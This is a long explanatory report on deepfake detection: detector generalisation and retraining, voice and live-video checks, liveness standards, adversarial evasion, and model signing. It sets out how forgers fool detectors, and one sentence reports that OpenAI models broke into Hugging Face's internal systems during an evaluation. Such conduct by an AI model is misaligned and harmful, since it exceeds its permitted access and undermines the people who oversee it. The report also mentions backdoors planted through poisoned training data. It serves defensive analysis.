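Ojha and colleagues proposed using frozen general features to keep "real" from becoming a sink class, the label for any image that lacks a known fake pattern. In the simplest version, the detector stores the features of many real and fake images and gives a new image the label of its nearest neighbour. An image is then labelled real only if its closest match is a real image. With only ProGAN fakes for training, this method was 26 points more accurate than the earlier classifier on unseen types of generator.

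That advantage didn't last. Chandra and colleagues later tested the same team's detector, UFD, on images circulating in 2024, and it did little better than guessing. General features seem to be a better starting point than training a network from scratch, but detectors built on them still need new data.

### How quickly retraining helps

Retraining on a new generator's output can restore accuracy almost completely. Richings and colleagues' detector caught 64% of the newer fakes at first, and 99% once it was trained on that version of the dataset. The best results required videos of about 100 people, which amounts to thousands of videos because the dataset has dozens of each person.

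When the new data covered only a few dozen people, updating the old detector worked better than starting again from a general image model. With about 100 people or more, starting again worked better, probably because the old detector had specialised in traces that the new fakes lacked. The difference was largest for avatars (videos animated from a single photograph), which the older data didn't include. With half of the new data, the F1 score on avatars was 81% for the fresh model and 62% for the updated one.

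The simplest way to keep a detector from forgetting old generators is to retrain it on all the data, old and new, at every update. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) describes this as effective but computationally intensive. In *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025) looked for a way that needs less computation. They simulated monthly updates from 2018 to 2025, using six datasets in order of release, and tested eight update methods on four small networks. Some methods replay a few old examples during each update, and others restrict how much the weights most important for detecting old fakes can change.

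Full retraining took about 155 times as much computing time as the updates. The best combination finished with an AUC of 93% across the datasets, compared with 96% for full retraining. But none of the methods made the detectors reliable on datasets that had not yet appeared. Average AUC on those datasets was between 47% and 57%, and the best result on the next dataset in more than 600 simulations was 59%.

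Fontana and colleagues conclude that every generator leaves a unique signature and that training once can never be enough. Their experiment doesn't quite support this. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the fakes in CIFAKE, the last dataset, and some of those in COCOFake, the dataset before it. The detectors still did poorly on CIFAKE after training on COCOFake, so something other than a new generator must have caused that failure. TwinD's results on datasets it wasn't trained on also count against the strongest version of the claim.

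Computing time is probably not the main cause of delay. Fully retraining these small networks took between 28 and 74 hours on one graphics card, and a training run for TwinD takes about an hour on a more powerful one. Collecting examples can take much longer, especially if the generator isn't publicly available. Richings and colleagues point out that researchers then have to find its fakes in circulation.

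The best evidence on a commercial product comes from BitMind. Miyachi and Uys tested three successive versions of its detectors on recent generators that were absent from the first version's training data:

| Version | AUC on images | AUC on video |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| January 2026 | 89.1% | 90.4% |
| April 2026 | 90.2% | 93.6% |

Most of the improvement on images came within about two months. New training data may not explain all of it, because the versions may also differ in design.

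The researchers also ran the April version on fakes made more than two months after its release. It caught 92% of the images and 80% of the videos, and these rates barely changed over the three weeks of the test. That suggests a fairly slow decline, but the test included no real items, so it couldn't measure false positives. It's also unclear how many of the fakes came from generators that appeared after April.

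BitMind runs a competition that pays participants to produce fakes its detectors miss, and output from a new generator can enter the competition's tests within hours. Customers don't benefit until BitMind trains and releases a new version. The versions in the study were two to three months apart, and the April version was still in service in July. None of these studies measured how long a detector took to recognise a new generator's output, but for this product a delay of several weeks to a few months seems likely. A free detector that nobody maintains is never retrained to recognise output from new generators. In 2026, nine detectors trained on the 2019 FaceForensics++ data had an average AUC of only 56% on DF26.

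## How well does detection work on cloned voices, live calls and identity checks?

During a phone call or an online account opening, the decision has to come within seconds or minutes, whereas someone checking a recorded video can spend a day on it, look for the original and ask a forensic analyst. The detector in a live check receives only a short stretch of compressed sound or video, and every false alarm delays a genuine customer or colleague.

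Many voice detectors analyse about four seconds of audio at a time, so they give about 450 verdicts in a 30-minute call. If each verdict has a 1% false positive rate, a genuine caller would set off four or five false alarms on average. Combining verdicts over a longer period can reduce false alarms but delays the warning, perhaps until after a fraudster has got what they wanted.

### Voices in the laboratory and on social media

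Voice researchers mostly report equal error rates, where guessing gives 50%. Their standard tests come from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges. The 2019 edition uses clean audio, with real speech recorded from about 100 people in an echo-free room. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), the latest edition, uses speech that volunteers recorded on many different devices, most of it put through telephone codecs or other compression.

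Three other collections come mainly from social media. The 2024 collection by Chandra and colleagues includes 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages. *Reality Check* (Schäfer and Steinebach, 2026) used SocialDF, which consists mostly of Instagram videos. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gathered short clips of 180 public figures from seven platforms, in 14 languages.

| Test set | Recordings | Equal error rates |
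|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | Clean laboratory speech | Below 8% for nine of 11 research detectors, 0.15% for the best |
| ASVspoof 5 | Volunteers' recordings, mostly compressed | 2.6% for the best entry in 2024, 0.14% for a commercial detector in 2026 |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Audio in circulation in 2024 | 43% to 55% for three free detectors, 15% to 21% after retraining |
| SocialDF | Mostly Instagram videos | 38% to 50% for five research detectors |
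| ML-ITW | Social-media clips in 14 languages | 40% to 50% for 11 research detectors, 11% for the same commercial detector |

The three free detectors that Chandra and colleagues tested had AUCs of at least 99% on ASVspoof 2019. On the 2024 recordings, none had an AUC above 58%, and one labelled every recording as fake. The best of eight commercial tools was 89% accurate. It caught 84% of the fakes and, judging by its precision, wrongly flagged about 7% of the real recordings.

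The commercial result is probably too favourable because of how the researchers labelled the audio. When they couldn't trace a recording's source, they called it fake only if it sounded fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed. This rule would often have excluded fakes that fooled those detectors.

Schäfer and Steinebach trained their detectors on ASVspoof 5. The lowest equal error rate was 5.9% on that dataset's test recordings and 37.9% on SocialDF, achieved by different detectors. With only the first four seconds of each SocialDF recording, the lowest rate was 47.9%, so longer samples helped. The researchers had used software to separate the speech from music, which may have damaged some traces of synthesis.

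An equal error rate also depends on setting the threshold after seeing the correct answers, which isn't possible on a live call. At the standard 50% threshold, three of the detectors labelled every full-length SocialDF recording as genuine. The paper also reports large falls in F1 with fixed thresholds, but it seems to calculate F1 differently for different thresholds, so the size of those falls is unclear. The winner of the ASVspoof 5 challenge had an equal error rate of 2.6%, but at the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance, it would have accepted every fake. The challenge didn't require entrants to adjust their scores to that threshold.

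The research detectors did little better than guessing on ML-ITW. One detector's equal error rate was 0.15% on ASVspoof 2019, 7% on an older collection of celebrity recordings in English, and 49% on ML-ITW. Some of the study's error rates may be too high, though. Another detector, XLSR+SLS, had an equal error rate of 40% on ASVspoof 2019 in this study but 0.2% in *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), so the two teams must have run it differently.

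### The newest commercial detectors

Speech DF Arena is a public leaderboard that pools results from 14 datasets. The lowest pooled equal error rate was 3.0% in September 2025. By July 2026, *Teffic-Audio* (2026) had reached 1.5%, and three commercial detectors had rates between 1.6% and 2.3%.

*Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, November 2026) reported even lower error rates on ASVspoof 5, with only 521 errors on 680,774 recordings. Its authors work for Neural Defend, the company that sells the detector. The 100-image comparison in which Neural Defend came first may not have been independent either, because its lead author shares the surname Deshmukh with one of them. On ML-ITW, the detector did far better than the research detectors but still missed 21% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the real clips.

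Suppose that 10 of a call centre's 10,000 callers use a cloned voice. At the error rates from ASVspoof 5, the detector would catch all 10 and falsely flag about 16 genuine callers. At those from ML-ITW, it would catch eight and falsely flag about 425. Phone calls contain less music and editing than social-media clips, so the true figures for a call centre may lie in between, but neither test measures those figures.

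A lower threshold wouldn't recover many of the missed fakes, because the detector rates most of them as very unlikely to be fake. On ML-ITW, 72% of them scored below 10%.

The detector also gives a single score to a whole recording, so it can miss a short synthetic passage in mostly real speech. In a test with partly faked recordings, it caught 95% of those that were at least half synthetic, but only 4% of those less than a tenth synthetic. A detector that averages over the whole call might therefore miss a caller who used a cloned voice for one sentence.

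### Phone lines, noise and unfamiliar languages

A phone codec saves data by discarding much of the sound that listeners don't need in order to understand speech. When part of the audio is lost on the way, the phone software fills the gap with a plausible guess. *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) explains that both steps can smooth away the small irregularities that detectors look for.

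Compression can badly affect a detector that has learned only from clean speech. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) tested a simple classifier built on ASVspoof 2019. Its equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% on speech that had passed through unfamiliar codecs. Heavier compression can also cause more errors. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a detector's error rate on laboratory speech was 0.3% without compression, 0.4% at 96 kilobits per second, and 8% at 12 kilobits per second.

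*Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that two neural codecs at low data rates mainly made detectors more likely to flag real speech as fake, while a third mainly made them more likely to miss fakes.

Recent detectors work much better on audio with ordinary phone compression. One entry in the 2024 challenge, *ASASVIcomtech* (2024), had an equal error rate of 1.2% on uncompressed audio and 5.0% overall, and did especially badly with one of the narrow-band phone codecs. By October 2026, the detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had rates between 2.9% and 3.5% on ten of the compressed conditions and 4.5% on the worst. Its rates varied more by voice generator, from 0.5% to 7.7%, so the generator now seems to matter more than phone compression.

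Neural Defend claims its product catches a cloned voice sent over WhatsApp or a mobile call as reliably as one in a clean file. Its results on ASVspoof 5 support this for recordings, with an equal error rate of 0.05% on uncompressed speech and at most 0.35% in any compressed condition. But nearly all of these conditions simulate the channel with software, and the test included no real conversations.

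An independent test on phone audio would be more convincing. The company Podonos runs a leaderboard with labels that vendors can't see, and Neural Defend ranks first of 28 systems with 99.93% accuracy. However, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), the leaderboard's real speech comes from three collections of people reading aloud, including the laboratory recordings used for ASVspoof 2019. Podonos had published no results from its telephone test by November 2026.

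Playing a fake through a loudspeaker hurts detection more than sending it through a codec. Neural Defend's detector caught 99.8% of cloned voices in their original form but only 57.6% after someone played them aloud and re-recorded them. A fraudster does much the same thing by holding a phone next to a laptop that is playing the fake. Echo seems to be part of the reason, since Dowerah and colleagues found that simulated room echo raised the equal error rates of three open detectors by about half.

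Background sound also makes detection harder. Even after Chandra and colleagues retrained their detectors on recordings from the same collection, accuracy was about 8 points lower on clips with background noise and 18 points lower on clips with music. The music mostly made detectors miss fakes, so a forger can benefit from adding it.

The effect of language is hard to predict. The retrained detectors were 7 points less accurate on non-English speech. On ML-ITW, one research detector had an equal error rate of 16% on French and another had 80%, so the second tended to score real French speech as more suspicious than fake. Neural Defend's detector caught 97% of the Spanish fakes and 57% of the Portuguese ones. In a different dataset, it wrongly flagged 22% of real Polish recordings, compared with at most 4.4% in seven other languages. A Polish bank could therefore get more than 100 times as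 many false alarms as the ASVspoof 5 result of 0.16% would suggest. Selvarajan and colleagues advise customers in Poland to test the detector on local speech first.

### Live video

A detector for video meetings can join the call as an extra participant or run on a user's computer. In either case, it gets the picture and sound only after the meeting software has compressed them, sent them over the network and rebuilt them. On a poor connection, the software may lower the resolution or drop frames. The detector samples the remaining frames and short stretches of sound, because analysing everything would take too much computing power. It has to keep sampling throughout the call, since a fraudster can turn a face swap on or off at any time.

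Video compression can remove most of a detector's advantage over guessing. In *SynthForensics* (2026), the best face-based detectors lost 25 to 40 points of AUC under heavy compression on one set of videos. They lost less on another set, where the real videos were laboratory recordings. The weakest detectors lost nothing because they were already close to guessing.

*DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) describes a test in actual video calls. The researchers built a calling app, recorded where people looked during conversations, and compared real participants with the output of two real-time deepfake programs. Their detector had an accuracy of 82.5% and an AUC of 88%. If it were wrong equally often about real and fake participants, it would wrongly flag more than one genuine participant in six. People with a squint might be wrongly flagged more often,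 because the researchers couldn't include enough of them in the data.

That was a proof of concept that its developers tested themselves. The independent comparisons of commercial video detectors described earlier used finished files, and even then the best tool in the 2024 test wrongly flagged about a fifth of the real videos. A vendor that cites such a test, or its own results on stored clips, hasn't shown how its product performs in a live meeting.

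### Fakes shown to the camera and fakes that bypass it

When a bank opens an account online, it usually asks the applicant for a picture of an identity document and a selfie. A liveness check then tries to establish that a real person is in front of the camera. A fraudster can attack this check in two ways:

- In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a screen with a deepfake on it.
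- In an injection attack, the fraudster feeds synthetic video into the software in place of the camera's picture, for instance through a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a webcam.

A screen in front of a camera produces glare and visible pixels, but an injected video has neither. Kévin Carta of the testing company CLR Labs explains in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that good liveness checks now recognise screens easily, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. Defences against injection can therefore check the device and the camera as well as the picture.

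Separate standards cover the two attacks. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers fakes presented to the camera. A laboratory measures the share of fakes that the product accepts (APCER) and the share of genuine users that it rejects (BPCER). The standard describes how to test and report, but the customer or certification scheme sets the pass mark.

CEN/TS 18099 covers injection attacks. CEN, the European standards body, approved it in October 2024 for provisional use, initially for three years (*Biometric data injection attack detection*, 2024). The laboratory tries to inject fakes and also tests genuine users. The specification does not cover presentation attacks or the evaluation of cryptographic components, according to the Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026). A product that has passed a test for only injection or only presentation attacks may have no defence against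 the other type.

Products that pass CEN/TS 18099 can also differ widely in how many genuine users they reject. iProov (2026), which sells face checks, states that the specification allows up to 15%, and claims that its own product rejected 1.3%. A pass covers only the product version and attacks that the laboratory tested, so it doesn't give a miss rate for deepfakes from a newer generator.

In its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publicly tested how well products detect presentation attacks. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports large differences between products. Of the 18 products tested, six were active and 12 were passive, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. The best active product, from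 Identy.io, accepted none of the attacks. Paravision (2026) claims that its product was the only passive one to meet all the department's thresholds, which would mean that the other 11 failed at least one.

Paravision also claims to have beaten the best active product on security, while Identy.io claims that no other product in the test accepted zero attacks. The two companies are presumably using different measures, and the tests differed too. According to *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), the passive products analysed stored samples, while the active ones had to take real users through the whole process. Neither result shows how well a product resists injection.

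Banks that recognise customers by voice need a separate check for synthetic speech. A voiceprint system compares the caller's voice with a stored sample of the customer's. The one tested in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) had a false acceptance rate of 0.01% in ordinary use, but voices from all three cloning systems often got through. The 0.01% rate applies to callers who sound different from the customer, while a clone is made to sound the same.

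### Where detection could have helped at Arup

In the Arup fraud, which Fortune reported in 2024, an employee made 15 transfers after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. A detector on the employee's computer could have examined several synthetic faces and voices during the call, and one alarm might have stopped the first transfer if the employee had believed it. But if the detector had flagged a fifth of real participants on earlier calls, people would probably have already learned to ignore it.

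The products that laboratories test under ISO/IEC 30107-3 and CEN/TS 18099 would probably not have been used, because people don't have to pass a liveness check to join an ordinary meeting. A face or voice check by the bank wouldn't have helped either, since the person who made the transfers was a real employee. Calling the finance director back on a known number could have exposed the fraud even if no software recognised the deepfakes.

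Phone fraud offers even fewer opportunities for detection. Dowerah and colleagues cite a Guardian report about fraudsters who imitated the voice of Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, and asked wealthy business people for money to free Italian journalists abroad. To catch such a call, a detector would have to run on the victim's phone or in the phone network.

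## What happens when the forger is trying to beat the detector?

A fake may change before it reaches a detector. Platforms and users compress, resize and screenshot files without trying to evade detectors. A forger may clean up a fake with common editing tools, or calculate changes that mislead a particular detector.

Published tests often mix these conditions. Gushchin and colleagues apply 35 kinds of processing to images, ranging from JPEG compression to calculated attacks. Deshmukh and colleagues call their 100 images "adversarial" because they picked difficult ones by hand, not because they calculated changes to them. This matters because a detector that works well on compressed images can still fail completely against calculated changes.

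### Ordinary handling

Gushchin and colleagues put each image through a random chain of one to five changes, mostly of moderate strength. On the hardest processed images, the best ready-made specialised detector had an AUC of 55%, and the best one retrained on their dataset had 75%. Repeated compression lowered detection performance even at its lowest setting.

Processing also changed which detector was best. Among the retrained detectors, DMID beat UFD on unprocessed images, but after processing UFD had an AUC of about 76% and DMID only 63%. An organisation that compares detectors on unprocessed images could therefore choose the wrong one.

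In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025), who work for the identity-checking company Sumsub, tested six free detectors on more than 500,000 face swaps. They report that fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 60%, but this is true for only one of the two face-swapping programs they used. Two detectors scored above 60% on images from Inswapper, and three did on images from SimSwap.

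The best detector on SimSwap images was SBI, which uses the self-blended images method described earlier. Its AUC was 95.5% on the original files, 85.5% after JPEG compression, and 38.6% after the researchers shrank the images to at most 128 pixels. They altered only the fakes, whereas a platform compresses real photographs too. A detector that flags compressed images as fake can therefore seem to improve. The AUC of another detector, MAT, rose from 80% to 88% after compression.

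### Cleaning up a fake with common tools

Pirogov and Artemev also ran the fakes through a face-enhancement program, which people use to sharpen features and smooth skin. This can make fakes harder for one detector to catch but easier for another. SBI's AUC on SimSwap images fell to 77.7%, while the AUC of a third detector, RECCE, rose from 57% to 69%.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this more systematically in *WildFakeToolBench*. They turned advice from public websites into 156 simple image-editing tools and tested them on 105 generated images against six detectors. Depending on the detector, the average tool worked on 3% to 23% of the fakes that detector had originally caught, and the best tool for that detector worked on 25% to 100%.

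Trying combinations of eight tools fooled every detector on more than 80% of those fakes. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers chose the eight tools for their success on the same images and counted an attack as successful if any of up to 1,275 versions passed. A forger with one attempt and no feedback would do much worse.

### Changes calculated to mislead a detector

A calculated change to an image can be too small to notice and still move a detector's score a long way. Suppose a detector adds up all the colour values in an image, each multiplied by +1 or −1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. If someone randomly raises or lowers each value by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 388, the square root of 150,528. An attacker who knows the signs can make every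 change move the score in the same direction, for a total of 150,528.

Calculated changes also damage real detectors, which are more complicated, far more than random noise does. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) found that random noise cut the average AUC of seven image detectors by 10% to 16% of its original value, while calculated changes with the same maximum size cut it by 65% to 87%.

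The attacker's chances depend on access to the detector:

- An attacker with a copy of the detector can calculate directly which changes lower its score.
- An attacker who can only query it has to submit different versions and learn from the scores or verdicts.
- An attacker with no access can calculate changes on a similar detector and hope that they transfer to the real target.

In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked the ProGAN-trained classifier that Ojha and colleagues later studied. Its AUC stayed above 94% under ordinary blurring and compression, but fell to 0.05% under calculated changes of at most one grey level. When Carlini and Farid instead calculated the changes using a weaker detector of their own, the classifier's AUC fell to 22%.

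One example was the generated portrait of Andrew Walz, a fictional congressional candidate whom a 17-year-old student had invented and Twitter had verified. The classifier rated the portrait 87% likely to be fake, but 99% likely to be real after an invisible change.

Reversing the verdicts of a detector with an AUC near zero wouldn't help, because forgers could then send unaltered fakes.

| Detectors | What the attacker had | Largest change, in grey levels | AUC before | AUC after |
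|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, Carlini and Farid | The detector | 1 | 95% | 0.05% |
| One classifier, Carlini and Farid | A similar detector | 1 | 96% | 22% |
| Seven detectors, Eddoubi and colleagues | The detector | 16 | About 70% to 99% | 0% to 5% |
| Seven detectors, Eddoubi and colleagues | The other six detectors | 16 | About 70% to 99% | 2% to 36% |
| Five newer detectors, Eddoubi and colleagues | Seven other detectors | 16 | 70% to 93% | 15% to 67% |

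The two studies aren't directly comparable. Eddoubi and colleagues altered real images as well as fakes, which lowers AUC further, and they don't describe changes of 16 grey levels as imperceptible. But when the attacker had a copy of the detector, changes of 8 grey levels were enough to lower every AUC to 3% or less.

Image changes calculated to fool one detector work best against other detectors of similar design. Changes calculated on a detector that used features from CLIP, a general vision model, reduced the AUC of two other CLIP-based detectors to 3% and 6%, while two conventional networks still had AUCs of 93% on the same images. Calculating the changes on several different detectors at once removed most of the protection that a different design gave.

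A forger can fool detectors that compare an image with its reconstruction, such as AEROBLADE, by altering a fake so that it reconstructs as poorly as a photograph does. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) showed this in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*. Their altered images also fooled other detectors of this type, even after the kinds of degradation that images undergo online.

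### Commercial services, video and voice

Eddoubi and colleagues also submitted 50 fakes to two commercial services before and after altering them. They calculated the changes using seven research detectors, without access to either service. Sightengine caught 33 of the original fakes and none of the altered ones, while Hive caught 30 of the originals and 22 of the altered ones. The researchers call these results preliminary because the sample is small. Still, Sightengine's result shows that this kind of attack can defeat a commercial detector.

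*CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) tested video detectors on 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians and 2,632 real political clips. Changing pixels by one grey level hid nearly every fake from published detectors that weren't built to resist attacks. When the changes were two grey levels, detectors built to resist attacks flagged at most 29% of the fakes.

The paper explains this by comparing two distances. A clip's margin is how far its score lies from the threshold, and an attack's reach is how far it can move the score. The clip keeps its label if its margin is larger than the reach. Reach grew almost in proportion to the size of the pixel changes, so

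grey levels a clip can withstand ≈ margin / reach at one grey level

The STREAM detector could withstand a change of only 0.08 grey levels on the median fake, which is less than the smallest possible change. Detectors built on an image model already trained on attacked images had medians between 5.3 and 8.4 grey levels.

Some video detectors read the motion data that compression stores in a file. When pixels could change by one grey level, only 5% to 11% of the blocks in a frame were guaranteed to keep the same motion data. These detectors can still look resistant because an attacker can't calculate directly through the compression step.

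An attacker who can only query a detector can also succeed. Cakiroglu and colleagues got a generated clip of an invented senator past STREAM using only the detector's scores. In *Proteus*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) describe a similar attack on the voice detector sold by their employer, Resemble AI. It tries sequences of everyday audio processing, such as added noise, echo and phone compression, and chooses among them by their effect on the detector. Some sequences reliably reversed the verdict while the speech stayed intelligible and the speaker recognisable.

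Voice detectors have received less of this testing than image detectors, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), which benchmarks twelve of them. Playing a cloned voice through a loudspeaker can already hide it from a detector, so forgers may not need calculated changes.

### Making real media look fake

The same methods can make a detector flag a genuine recording as fake, which Cakiroglu and colleagues call framing. Four published detectors flagged nearly every real clip after changes of one grey level. *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025) reports a 100% success rate against UFD, an image detector, both in passing fakes off as real and in getting real images flagged as fake.

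In Carlini and Farid's test, making the classifier label real images as fake was harder than making it label fakes as real. They had to change the lowest-order bit of 1% of the pixels to make it misjudge half of the fakes, and of almost 7% to make it misjudge half of the real images. Neither change would be visible, so the difference offers little protection.

Ordinary processing can also make real media look fake. Gushchin and colleagues found that neural compression, which uses a neural network to store and rebuild an image, mainly increased false alarms in specialised detectors. The general-purpose models they tested raised more false alarms and missed fewer fakes after every group of changes. *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024) predicted the same problem for a new image standard based on neural compression.

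It is sometimes unclear whether an alarm is false. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) points out that a phone's digital zoom may use a generative model to sharpen a licence plate that the lens couldn't resolve, so an authentic photograph may show invented characters. A detector that flags the photograph could be correct that AI generated some of the pixels, even though nobody intended to deceive.

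False alarms help people who want to deny a genuine recording. Once fakes are common, someone can dismiss damaging evidence as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. In a 2025 case that Cakiroglu and colleagues cite, White House staff confirmed that a video was genuine, but the US president later said AI had made it. A false alarm from a well-known detector would make such a denial more convincing. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) cites evidence that warnings about manipulated media can make people more likely to call authentic clips fake, without making them better at spotting deepfakes.

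Anyone who still has the original file can run the detector on both it and the circulating copy. If the detector flags only the copy, a change to the copy probably caused the alarm.

### Training on attacked examples

The most common defence is to train the detector on files altered to fool it, labelled with the correct answers. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) tested this defence on five face-deepfake detectors against three attacks. The table gives the average share of attacked images that the detectors misclassified after training with the method that worked best on familiar data.

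| Images | Detector used to calculate the attack | Before defence | After defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as training | Same design | 85.7% | 16.1% |
| Same dataset as training | Different design | 68.7% | 14.4% |
| Unfamiliar dataset | Same design | 53.0% | 55.7% |
| Unfamiliar dataset | Different design | 55.8% | 54.1% |

The defence worked well on familiar data but made almost no difference on unfamiliar data. One of the other training methods raised the error rate from 53% to 66%. The detectors already made many mistakes on unfamiliar images without any attack, so the attacks account for only part of the error there.

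Even the good results are probably too favourable, because the researchers calculated the test attacks using undefended detectors. An attacker with a copy of the defended detector would probably do better.

The effect of this training on accuracy varies. AUC on unaltered images changed by about one point on the familiar dataset and rose slightly on the other. But according to *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025), such training often lowers accuracy on unaltered images considerably. In *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026), the reconstruction-based detector DIRE lost much of its accuracy on unaltered images after this training and still failed on nearly all the attacked ones.

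Cakiroglu and colleagues also report false alarms for their detector, Tau-Anchor, which is trained on attacked real and fake clips to push the scores of the fakes nearest the threshold further above it. It still flagged 67% of fakes altered by two grey levels. It wrongly flagged 8% of unaltered real clips, compared with 11% to 15% for published detectors, and 14% of real clips altered to look fake. If 1% of clips were fakes altered by two grey levels and the rest were unaltered real clips, about one in 13 of Tau-Anchor's alarms would be correct.

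### Combining detectors, limiting queries and secrecy

Attacks transfer poorly between different designs, so an organisation can run dissimilar detectors together. Pandey suggests pairing reconstruction-based methods with detectors that withstand processing better. The combined false positive rate depends on how the organisation combines the verdicts. If two detectors each have a 5% false positive rate and their errors are independent, the combined rate is 9.75% when either one can raise an alarm. Requiring both to agree lowers it to 0.25%, but then a forger has to fool only one of them. An attack calculated on several designs at once may fool both.

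Limiting queries doesn't add false positives, though it inconveniences honest users with many files to check. Li and colleagues didn't test a limit, but their results give a rough idea of the benefit. With up to five versions of each image, the best tool made a detector called FakeVLM miss 46% of the fakes it had previously caught. The best sets of tools reached 63% with up to 15 versions and 92% with up to 75. These figures apply to a forger who already knows which tools work best. Hiding the detector's scores blocks attacks that rely on them, but not the attacks Li and colleagues tested, in which the forger sees only a verdict of real or fake.

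A query limit doesn't stop transfer attacks, which need no queries. Keeping the model private helps somewhat, because the attacker must then rely on transfer or queries. The strongest attack in the study by Serrano and colleagues succeeded on 99.6% of images when the attacker had a copy of the detector and on 89.8% when the attacker had one of a different design. But secrecy didn't protect Sightengine. It also prevents outsiders from examining the detector, which matters because a supplier of training data can plant a backdoor in it, as *Where the Devil Hides* (2025) shows.

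Carlini and Farid note that a forger who acts after a detector's release needs only one successful attack, whereas the defender has to stop them all. But time can also help the defender. Months later, the defender may have learned the forger's methods and can recheck old material. This helps a fact-checker with an archive of news photographs, but it is too late for a company that has already sent money because of a forgery.

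## What can signatures, provenance records and watermarks show that detection cannot?

Scanners and detectors estimate whether an item looks malicious or synthetic, and a skilled forger can change how it looks. If a named source signed the item, anyone can determine whether it is exactly what that source released, without knowing which attack or generator to expect.

If a publisher signs its releases, a user can reject a fake copy without analysing any code. In May 2026, someone uploaded a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter to Hugging Face, with a nearly identical description. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, reports that the copy's instructions told users to run a program that stole passwords. The malicious code was in a function whose name suggested that it verified the download. According to the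 report, the copy reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though that number was almost certainly inflated.

### Signing and checking a model

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, a common one, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results. Suppose a toy model has one weight and its file contains only the character 2. The file's hash begins with `d4735e3a`. Changing the weight to 3 alters a single bit of the file, but the hash then begins with `4e074085`. Changing one weight among billions also produces a very different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

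To check a model against a hash, the user needs a trustworthy copy of the correct hash, and the hub that hosts the model may not provide one. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes how OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's internal systems during an evaluation. An intruder with enough access to a hub could replace both a model and the hash displayed beside it, but couldn't produce the publisher's digital signature.

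The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. It works with several kinds of key, including those from Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the process goes like this:

1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model, including the weights and settings, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
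2. The publisher logs in with an existing account. Sigstore issues a certificate that links a signing key to that account and soon expires, so the publisher has no permanent key to protect.
3. The software signs the whole manifest, and the signature and certificate go into a public log.
4. A user downloads the model and its signature file, and tells the verification program whose signature to expect.
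5. The program hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature and the signer's identity.

If an attacker changes one weight after step 3, the new hash doesn't match the manifest. If the attacker also updates the manifest, the signature no longer matches it. The attacker can sign the new manifest, but unless they have taken over the publisher's account, the signature will carry a different identity from the one the user expects. If they have taken over the account, the public log helps the publisher notice signatures it didn't make, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains. The publisher may notice only after people have downloaded the model.

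A check can fail without an attack, because the hash also changes when a download is incomplete or when someone converts the model to a safer format or rounds its weights to save memory. Whoever converts a model has to sign the new version, and users then have to trust that person as well.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Google (2025), which helped develop the signing software, says the guarantee holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the publisher would sign the backdoored weights and every later signature check would pass.

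A valid signature also doesn't show that the signer deserves trust. In an experiment, Google's model hub, Kaggle, automatically signed each model with the uploader's identity. The "signed" status confirms which account uploaded the model, not that the model is authentic, as OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says it does. A fraudster's upload would also get a valid signature. The fake Privacy Filter came from an account called "Open-OSS", which a hurried user might take for OpenAI's.

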